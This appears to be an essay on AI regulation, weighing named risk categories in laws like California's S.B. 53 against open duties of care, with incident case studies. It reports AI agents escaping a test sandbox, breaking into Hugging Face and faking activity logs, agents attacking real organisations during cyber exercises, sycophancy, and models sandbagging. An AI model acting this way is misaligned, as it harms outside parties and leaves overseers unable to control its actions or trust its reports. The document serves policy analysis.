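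S.B. 53 would not have helped, because it doesn't name flattery as a danger and harm spread thinly over many users would hardly count as a single incident. A law that named sycophancy probably would have helped, because OpenAI knew enough to start adding tests for it within days of the withdrawal. The EU's duties for the most capable models might have covered it if someone had judged flattery to be a large-scale risk, but those duties only began that August.

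### Companion chatbots

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days because it was watching how people used the update. Harm from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, took longer to come to light. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. California's governor signed S.B. 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

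The lawsuit came about eight months after the death. California enacted S.B. 243 a year later, and companies had to comply nearly three months after that. The law requires operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

Nothing in S.B. 53's list would have made a developer test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, so this is clearly a failure of categories. The legislature dealt with the gap by passing a separate law, as the EU later did for sexual deepfakes. That law, S.B. 243, became law two weeks after S.B. 53.

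### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were separately testing unreleased models when they found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies say the weaknesses are mathematical, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods.

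Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies haven't named an affected algorithm and that official descriptions differ. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both descriptions could be right, since an attack that few people can carry out could still expose important secrets.

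S.B. 53 covers only part of this danger. Its list of routes to catastrophe would include an AI agent using such a weakness to empty bank accounts without supervision. It probably wouldn't include criminals asking a model to find the weakness and then carrying out the attack themselves, because, unlike the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't list help with cyber weapons.

The gap did no damage here because both companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, even though S.B. 53 doesn't require it. The law also doesn't require a developer to report a dangerous discovery as an incident if nothing has gone wrong yet. Large developers do have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). California might have learned of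 the weaknesses from such a summary, though possibly months later, and only if the developer counted them as a catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's models and the reporting threshold

The Hugging Face incident began as a test of hacking ability, one of the dangers on the legal lists. To measure that ability, OpenAI ran its models without their usual safeguards, in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

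Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI says its security team also noticed the unusual activity. Neither company learned of the attack from the test's results.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under S.B. 53. KQED says this was partly because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But S.B. 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one, deception of the developer, has an exception for evaluations.

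The main obstacle is the requirement of harm. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and here it apparently caused neither. Unauthorised access to a model's weights also counts only if it causes an injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but OpenAI's models came nowhere near causing 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

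The state might have had a better case under the deception provision. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. In late August, after Snow's statement, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the incident. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to mislead OpenAI, the exception probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

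California could fix this by dropping the injury requirement for loss of control, without adding a new category. The July text of the FRONTIER Act omits that requirement, and would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack. A lower threshold would mean more reports, and a spokesperson for the state office told Mission Local that S.B. 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But serious escapes still seem rare enough that officials could read a report on each one.

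Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes S.B. 1047 would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test his claim. Wiener is also running for Congress and has an interest in showing he was right. His case is stronger on prevention because S.B. 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have asked how well OpenAI had isolated its tests.

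Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) linked to the incident in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, but only of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Depending on how the bill defines such harm, the Secretary might have had trouble using this power against models that had so far only stolen test answers.

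### Tests that looked for something else

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, a similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so this incident would also fall below S.B. 53's threshold.

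AISI discovered the problem because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The exercise measured whether agents could solve the challenge, and nobody was monitoring the runs live for behaviour outside its scope. If a law had required a hacking test, this exercise would probably have met the requirement, and the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

Anthropic has also investigated four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after searching old transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

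Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not revealed misconduct this severe. It had tested for recklessness and seen milder examples, but it had never run a hacking exercise that both gave conflicting signs of whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

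A legislator could hardly have written that test into a statute in advance. S.B. 53 already names evasion of control, which is about as specific as a legal category can reasonably be. The missing detail was in the design of the test, which the law leaves to the developer.

Even a well-designed test can be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the AISI exercise and found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results for other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A developer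 who discounted every such case could pass almost any test of this kind.

### Teams of agents

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results carry over to teams. They asked one agent, or a team of nine running on the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the programming among the other eight.

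The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brought the average to $1,445.

Teams of agents chose safety less often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The difference was around 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

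Much of the difference arose because agents in teams treated safety as somebody else's job. Teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and a team agent that noticed patients would die was less likely to try to fix the problem. Accounting for these behaviours removed 84% of the single agents' advantage. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

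In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to weigh popularity against misinformation. The difference between teams and single agents was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. Such failures are therefore hard to predict, and a developer can't assume that the result of one team test holds for other work. The study used only Anthropic's models and involved no real patients.

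S.B. 53 wouldn't cover this failure, because the model dangers it lists don't include a badly written medical program. In the EU, a sepsis program would probably count as a medical device under Annex I, so the AI Act's accuracy requirements would apply to it from August 2028. An assessor who ran the finished program on patients with known diagnoses would see the missed cases, whether one agent or nine had written it.

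### A danger the list got right

S.B. 53 became law in September 2025, before AI models became very good at hacking, and its list already included unsupervised cyberattacks. Seven months later, tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed a large jump in this ability.

AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025, and it solved 73% of them. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview's release.

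The category was the right one, but S.B. 53 may deserve little of the credit. It doesn't require any particular hacking test, and it has no authority over AISI, a British body. According to the statute, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so they might well have tested for hacking without it. The law is more likely to matter for a developer that would otherwise skip such tests or withhold the results.

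The same model is also an example of what tests before use can miss. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting its staff use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Runs in Anthropic's four hacking incidents lasted up to 34 hours, so a 24-hour review would have ended before the longest one did.

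## What is lost when the law names no categories?

A legislature could avoid omitting a category by listing none and instead requiring AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm. That duty could have covered GPT-4o's flattery and companion chatbots that talk to suicidal teenagers, and it could cover problems that emerge later. But if the legislature doesn't decide what to test, the developer has to decide before release, and a court may decide differently afterwards.

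### What a named category is good for

Suppose one law requires developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and another requires only reasonable care. A developer releases a model without running any biology test. Under the first law, an inspector can prove a breach by asking for the results and finding that there are none. Under the second, the inspector has to show that a careful developer would have run the test. The developer can reply that its other safeguards made the test unnecessary, and can probably find an expert who agrees. Even if the inspector wins, the model may already have been on sale for years.

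The first law also helps developers who want to comply, because their lawyers can tell them before the release whether they have done enough.

Named categories also make results comparable. If each of New York City's auditors had chosen what to measure, Gerchick and colleagues would have had 116 audits that they couldn't combine into one dataset.

A list also makes the choice of priorities public. Specialists who spend a month testing for biological weapons can't spend that month testing for election manipulation. Legislators may choose badly between them, or listen too closely to lobbyists, but when the choice is written into law, voters can read it, object to it and hold the legislators responsible.

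A specific duty is easier for a willing authority to enforce, but it does not guarantee enforcement, as the small number of published audits in New York City shows.

### When is a rule worth writing?

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by whether someone works out what the law requires before people act or afterwards in court. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply. The work behind a rule serves every later case, so a rule is more worthwhile when similar cases come up often.

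Suppose it costs $5 million more to write a detailed duty to test for help with biological weapons than to write "take reasonable care". Under the rule, settling what a developer must do costs $50,000 for each new model. Under the standard it costs $300,000, because every developer commissions its own legal advice and some end up in court. The rule pays for itself after

*N* = 5,000,000 ÷ (300,000 − 50,000) = 20 models.

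Fast technical change affects this calculation in two ways:

| Covered models a year | Years until the rule is out of date | Models the rule serves | Net saving from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | $7.5 million |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | −$2.5 million |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | $5 million |

A rule that goes out of date within a year may never justify the work of writing it, but fast change often also means the rule covers more models in that time. If a test stays useful for three generations of models and seven developers have to run it, the rule covers 21 models, whether a generation lasts a year or four months.

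The legislature doesn't speed up, however. Suppose a test stays useful for three generations and the legislature takes 18 months to replace an outdated one. If a generation lasts a year, the test is useful for 36 months and outdated for 18, or a third of the time. If a generation lasts four months, the test is useful for 12 months and outdated for 18, or 60% of the time. While the test is outdated, developers still have to pay for it even though it provides little information.

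The case for naming a danger in law is stronger than the case for naming a test. Biological weapons will probably remain a danger for decades, so naming them could be worth the effort even with two or three new models a year. A particular set of questions about laboratory methods might be useful only until the next generation of models.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule because it costs them less to find out what it requires. This matters most for small organisations. A shop owner who buys a hiring tool won't pay a lawyer to predict what "reasonable care" means, whereas OpenAI can afford to. The argument is therefore stronger for New York City's hiring law than for S.B. 53, which puts most of its duties on a few large companies.

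Some complaints about rules apply only to simple rules. Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A speed limit of 50 mph is a crude rule, but a legislature can write a rule with different limits for rain, ice and darkness. New York City's council could likewise write a longer list of groups without switching to a standard.

Standards can become more specific as courts decide cases. Thousands of employers use hiring tools, so useful rulings on them might build up within a few years. Rulings on frontier models would build up much more slowly, because there are few developers to sue and many cases settle before a judge rules.

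### Do companies drop tests that no law requires?

Developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, so they show what companies do when they choose the categories themselves. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

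Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion. Under the first framework, OpenAI could release a model rated medium but not one that it still rated high after adding safeguards. A rise from medium to high on persuasion could therefore have blocked a release.

OpenAI explained the change by saying that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for tracking a capability, without saying which one it failed, and that many of persuasion's risks need solutions from society as a whole. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm has to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic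 damage. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts disagreed about the change. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* suggested that persuasion had failed the last criterion, since its harms build up gradually and people may be able to correct them. It accepted that this can be a good reason to leave a risk out, but argued that a company should track risks long before they become serious. A manipulated election is also hard to undo once the winner has taken office.

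OpenAI announced the removal and listed it in a change log, and there is no proof that it acted to avoid a bad score. But nobody outside the company could overrule the decision, and the public lost a series of results just as the scores were rising.

The same revision also shows the benefit of leaving the list to a company. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own and began studying "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A statute that copied the 2023 list would have required OpenAI to keep testing persuasion and would not have mentioned sandbagging.

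### Manipulation returns, without a test

OpenAI brought the category back in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The document covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. The EU's Code of Practice names this risk and S.B. 53 doesn't, so the Code is the most likely reason OpenAI restored the category. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remains in force alongside the new one.

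The new document also sets a lower threshold for harm. It uses California's figure of $1 billion and counts incidents that kill more than 50 people, whereas the older framework required thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

But naming the risk did not restore the old evaluation. OpenAI sets out three levels of capability for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control. It sets out none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory", and argues that monitoring a model after release may be better than testing it before. That is reasonable for influence operations, whose success depends partly on how many fake accounts a campaign controls and who follows them. But relying on monitoring also means the public still has no score to compare with the one from before April 2025.

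### What other developers changed

The clearest example of a company weakening its own commitments comes from xAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared xAI's draft safety framework of February 2025 with the version it published that August. The final version dropped a commitment to let outside experts test xAI's safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with "we may notify", and removed specific capability thresholds. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

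xAI may have decided that the thresholds were too low to indicate real danger. However, it published no explanation, so an outsider can't distinguish a correction from an excuse. Under a statutory threshold, xAI would have had to persuade a legislature or a regulator first.

Google DeepMind's changes went in both directions. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of the pace as an example. In September 2025 the company replaced that threshold with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Its framework covered harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had chosen not to cover. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a new kind of threshold, the tracked capability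 level, in some areas.

Anthropic made the largest change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, recounts that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to a unilateral pause. It also replaced many firm requirements with public goals and promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

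Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and governments had moved slowly. The thresholds had also turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the result was still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

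This weakens part of the case for specificity. A statute can make it easy to prove that a developer ran no biology test, but not that a model has crossed a threshold when the best available test is inconclusive. If a law had fixed Anthropic's thresholds in 2023, the regulator would have faced the same ambiguity, perhaps with less access to the evidence.

Company policies change much faster than statutes. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies that show most of the changes between versions, so readers can see what it removed, but they can't stop it from removing things.

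### Twelve frameworks and the risks nobody had listed

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, also assessed the frameworks that twelve developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, drawn from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than loose ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

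Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 51%. The assessment first appeared in December 2025 and covers Anthropic's previous policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers call aspirational. They scored what companies had written down, so a careful company with a short document could score poorly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 with its framework, which came third. The totals are therefore a poor guide to which developer is safest.

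Most importantly here, eight of the twelve companies scored 0% on committing to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the other four scored 10%. Most frameworks covered two to four familiar dangers, usually without explaining why the company had left others out. OpenAI's first framework included a process for finding new categories, but the researchers found no equivalent in the second.

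When the law named no categories, companies wrote short, closed lists of their own instead of searching with an open mind, and they could change those lists whenever they liked. If a legislature refuses to write a list, each company may write its own.

These frameworks don't show what would happen under a strict duty of care. Until recently, a developer that missed a danger risked little more than embarrassment. If victims could sue over any serious harm the developer should have foreseen, it would have a stronger reason to look further. The evidence counts mainly against laws that let developers write their own duties. Under S.B. 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which also gives it a reason to promise less, with wording such as "We may consider pausing" that is almost impossible to break.

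### Hazardous air pollutants, with and without a list

American law has regulated hazardous air pollutants both with and without a list of them in the statute. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control these pollutants but didn't name them. The agency had to identify each one, propose limits within 180 days of listing it, and set final limits within another 180 days.

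Over the next twenty years the EPA listed eight pollutants: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides, inorganic arsenic and coke oven emissions. It set limits for all but the last. Benzene, which causes leukaemia, went on the list in 1977, and the first limits followed in 1984, about six years late.

In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the Clean Air Act. The EPA had previously regulated seven in twenty years, and at that pace it would have needed 540 years to regulate 189.

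Congress also changed how limits were set. The 1970 Act required limits that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". Scientists often couldn't identify a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer, so the Act seemed to require zero emissions, which could have closed whole industries. Listing a pollutant gave the EPA a short deadline for that decision, so the agency had good reason to delay listing. The 1990 amendments instead based the first round of limits on what cleaner plants already achieved. Existing plants in large industrial categories generally had to match at least the average of the best-performing 12%.

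We can't tell how much of the later progress came from the list and how much from the more practical limits. The EPA might have faced 189 arguments about zero emissions if Congress had added the 189 names but kept the old test, and it might have listed many more pollutants on its own if Congress had changed only the test. With the list, the EPA no longer had to prove that a substance belonged on it before starting work, but it still finished its first round of limits several years after the November 2000 deadline.

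### Thirty-one years to add one chemical

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act let the EPA add to the list of hazardous air pollutants by regulation, and anyone can petition for an addition. The agency made its first addition in January 2022, more than 31 years after Congress wrote the list. It added 1-bromopropane, a solvent used to clean metal parts and clothes.

A trade group had petitioned for the addition in October 2010, and New York State's environmental agency did the same in 2011. The law gives the EPA 18 months to decide on a petition. The EPA granted these two in June 2020 and took until January 2022 to amend the list.

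The trade group represented makers of older solvents that competed with 1-bromopropane, and several of those solvents were already on the list. A company whose own product is on a list has a reason to point out an unlisted rival. AI developers could do the same if a law covered their products but not a competitor's.

Removals came sooner. Congress had to pass a joint resolution in 1991 to remove hydrogen sulphide, which had been listed because of a clerical error. The EPA took caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon, off the list in 1996, and the solvent methyl ethyl ketone in 2005.

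The EPA was slow both before and after 1990, but Congress greatly improved what happened when the agency did nothing. Pollutants had previously stayed unregulated unless the EPA acted, whereas after 1990, 189 of them stayed on the list unless it acted. The change did not make the EPA quicker to recognise new dangers.

### How far do chemicals resemble AI models?

A list of air pollutants from 1990 can still be useful because benzene is the same molecule it was in 1970, and two competent laboratories will measure nearly the same amount of it in an air sample. An AI model may be out of date within months, and its test results can change with details as small as the name a scenario gives the AI. A 31-year delay would also do far more damage for AI. In 1995 nobody could have listed the dangers of a language model that writes software and sends email, because no such model existed.

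The history of the Clean Air Act therefore supports naming dangers that will probably last, such as biological weapons or racial discrimination in hiring, especially if the regulator would otherwise have to prove each one before acting. It offers little support for writing a particular AI test into statute. The closest equivalent is a method for measuring benzene, which still works when a factory buys new equipment.

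It also suggests that an agency with the power to add categories may not use it. The European Commission hasn't yet added a use to the AI Act's list either, though it has had much less time. In both cases a listing imposes high costs on companies, so officials can expect opposition to every addition. They might add categories more readily if a listing only required a company to run a test and report the result.

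## How can a law name categories and still adapt?

A legislature can name lasting dangers in a statute and still let someone else address new ones. It can do this in at least seven ways, and most laws combine several.

| Design | How it works | Who decides | How soon it can reach a new danger | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum list plus a residual duty | Developers test for named dangers and search for others | Developer, with a regulator checking | As soon as the developer finds it | Nobody searches very hard |
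| Delegated power | An agency adds and removes entries | Agency | Weeks to decades | The agency never adds anything, or mostly removes |
| Scheduled review or expiry | Somebody must reconsider the list by a set date | Reviewer, then usually the legislature | A year or more | The review changes nothing, or useful rules lapse |
| Additions triggered by incidents | A serious incident starts a deadline for a new test | Agency | Weeks or months after the incident | Harms that nobody reports never start the deadline |
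| Codes and technical standards | The statute sets an aim and experts keep the list | Drafting committee | About a year | Companies dominate the drafting |
| Licensed verifiers | Outside bodies choose the methods and must keep them current | Verifier, under an agency | Days or weeks | Developers pick lenient verifiers |
| Liability for outcomes | Developers pay for harm, listed or not | Court | No listing needed, but a ruling takes years | Victims don't know what harmed them, or the developer can't pay |

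### How fast can a list change?

Legislators can draft a bill quickly, but passing one is harder. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. California's yearly review of its definitions faces the same problem, because the legislature must still vote on any change.

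Agencies with delegated power can be very slow too. The EPA took 31 years to add one chemical. But American drug law lets the Attorney General put a new drug on the list of controlled substances with 30 days' notice if this is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The listing lapses after two years, or three with an extension, unless officials complete the ordinary procedure first. Congress allowed this because drug makers can alter a molecule faster than officials can study it.

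An expiry date makes a legislature decide whether to renew a law, but the law lapses if the legislature doesn't act in time. Until July 2023, American inspectors checked security at plants that held dangerous amounts of any of about 300 listed chemicals. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend their authority, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, so the authority expired and the inspections stopped. An AI law could avoid this by letting particular tests expire while the duty to test for the danger continues.

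Incidents can also trigger new assessments. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce could order a new assessment of one of the largest developers after a critical safety incident, but couldn't add a danger to the list. This design also depends on somebody reporting the incident. The text would let members of the public do so confidentially, but ARI criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation of its rules.

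### The EU's code: four named risks and a search for more

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they meet their duties under the EU AI Act by following its code of practice. The code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that every developer who signs the code must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

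Developers must also search for risks beyond the four named ones. A developer starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It uses what it knows about its model and similar ones to list the ways the model could contribute to each type, then decides which of these risks are serious and widespread enough to count as systemic. It treats those like the four named risks: it tests for them, decides how much risk is acceptable, adds safeguards and reports to the Commission's AI Office. The testing must include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour.

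A search for risks beyond the four named ones could have covered GPT-4o's flattery if the code had been in force, because the code gives public mental health as an example of what a developer might consider. But a developer can search briefly, decide that nothing else is systemic and assess only the four named risks. The AI Office can question that decision, but the public may see only a summary.

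Naming risks in the code probably has more effect than requiring companies to search for unlisted ones. OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published frameworks after the code named it. But most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had made no commitment to look for unlisted kinds of risk. Not all of those companies had written their frameworks to follow the code, so this is only weak evidence about how well the EU's search requirement works.

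Changing the four named risks would take another round of drafting, and the first took most of a year. The Commission expects to review the code at least every two years. Companies can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety chapter. Developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

### China's standard: new questions for an old list

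China's national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and output too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The discrimination group includes age and health, which New York City's audit law leaves out. Its last entry covers other kinds of discrimination.

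The standard is formally a recommendation, but many public chatbots need a safety assessment before launch, and companies use the standard to prepare for it.

Testers use a bank of questions that covers the whole list, and the company must keep refreshing the questions. The national standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, which calls for at least 2,000 questions and recommends updating them at least once a month. Under that document, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

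Refreshing the questions makes it harder to train a model on the test, because a chatbot trained on January's questions would face some new ones in February. Refreshing them also lets testers add new slang or a new trick for getting past safeguards without waiting for anyone to amend the standard.

But with a single pass mark for all 31 risks, a chatbot can pass even if it fails completely on one of them. Under the 2024 document, some risks need only 20 of the 2,000 questions, so about ten would come up in a sample of 1,000. A chatbot that failed all ten and answered everything else acceptably would score 99%. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, though the result for a risk with only ten questions would depend heavily on chance.

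Updating the questions also doesn't add new risks to the list. The list covers training data and the content a service generates, so it would largely miss an agent that broke into another company's computers. Adding agents' actions would require revising the standard, and turning the 2024 document into a national standard took 14 months.

### Verifiers who must keep up

The July FRONTIER Act would leave the choice of methods to independent verification organizations. To get a licence, an organization would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and explaining how it would update its methods as technology and companies' model development practices change. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence on finding that technology had made the methods obsolete.

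Verifiers would report on each of the largest developers at least every six months. If a verifier concluded that a new ability had undermined one of its earlier findings, the verifier would have seven days to submit another report. The developer would then have seven days to explain what it would do. By comparison, New York City took more than nine months to write its audit rule and start enforcing it.

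However, the methods could change while the dangers the law covers stayed the same. Under the July text, a method is obsolete if it can no longer verify protection against catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it. A verifier could have excellent methods for assessing biological weapons risk and no duty to check for flattery or biased hiring. The Chinese standard has a similar gap, since its questions change but its list is fixed.

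The developer would also choose the verifier. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace. Competition might produce better tests, but the company being examined pays the verifier and may prefer one that finds little. The bill's protections against this include conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report on verifiers' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The bill doesn't have the agency assign the verifier, though that would remove the problem more directly.

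Verifiers would have a strong reason to be careful, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified fell short. The exception would be if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception would give verifiers a reason to recommend dozens of fixes to protect themselves, and developers would struggle to tell which ones mattered.

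Victims of a catastrophe could generally sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations might accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for carelessness. If only three organizations had licences, an official might hesitate to revoke one, because the other two might not have enough staff to take over the work.

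It could also easily be 18 months after the bill became law before developers had to hire a verifier. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the hiring requirement would start a year after the first verifier with room for a client got its licence.

Hashim and colleagues report that Rep. Trahan's November revision still relies on verification organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards. They don't say whether it keeps the rule on obsolete methods. The MONITOR Act would also use verification organizations. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will start work before Congress has decided who should qualify for a licence.

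### Looking for failures nobody has named

A residual duty is only useful if people can search for failures without knowing in advance what they are. The simplest method is to let experts use a model without a script. A doctor might notice that a model gives worse advice to patients who sound anxious, which nobody would have thought to test. But companies can easily dismiss an expert's impression, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

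Automated auditing agents can search far more conversations. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic described an agent that could talk to a model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. They tested it on a model they had trained to have a hidden flaw. The model gave the kinds of answers that an automated grader wrongly preferred. The agent identified the flaw in 13% of its investigations. When a second agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

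If five investigations each had an independent 13% chance of success, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The combined result was lower, probably because the investigations tended to miss the same things and the second agent had to recognise the right answer among wrong ones. Today's agents are much more capable and may well do better. But the researchers could calculate a success rate only because they had planted the flaw themselves. Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary model has, so nobody can say what share an audit has found.

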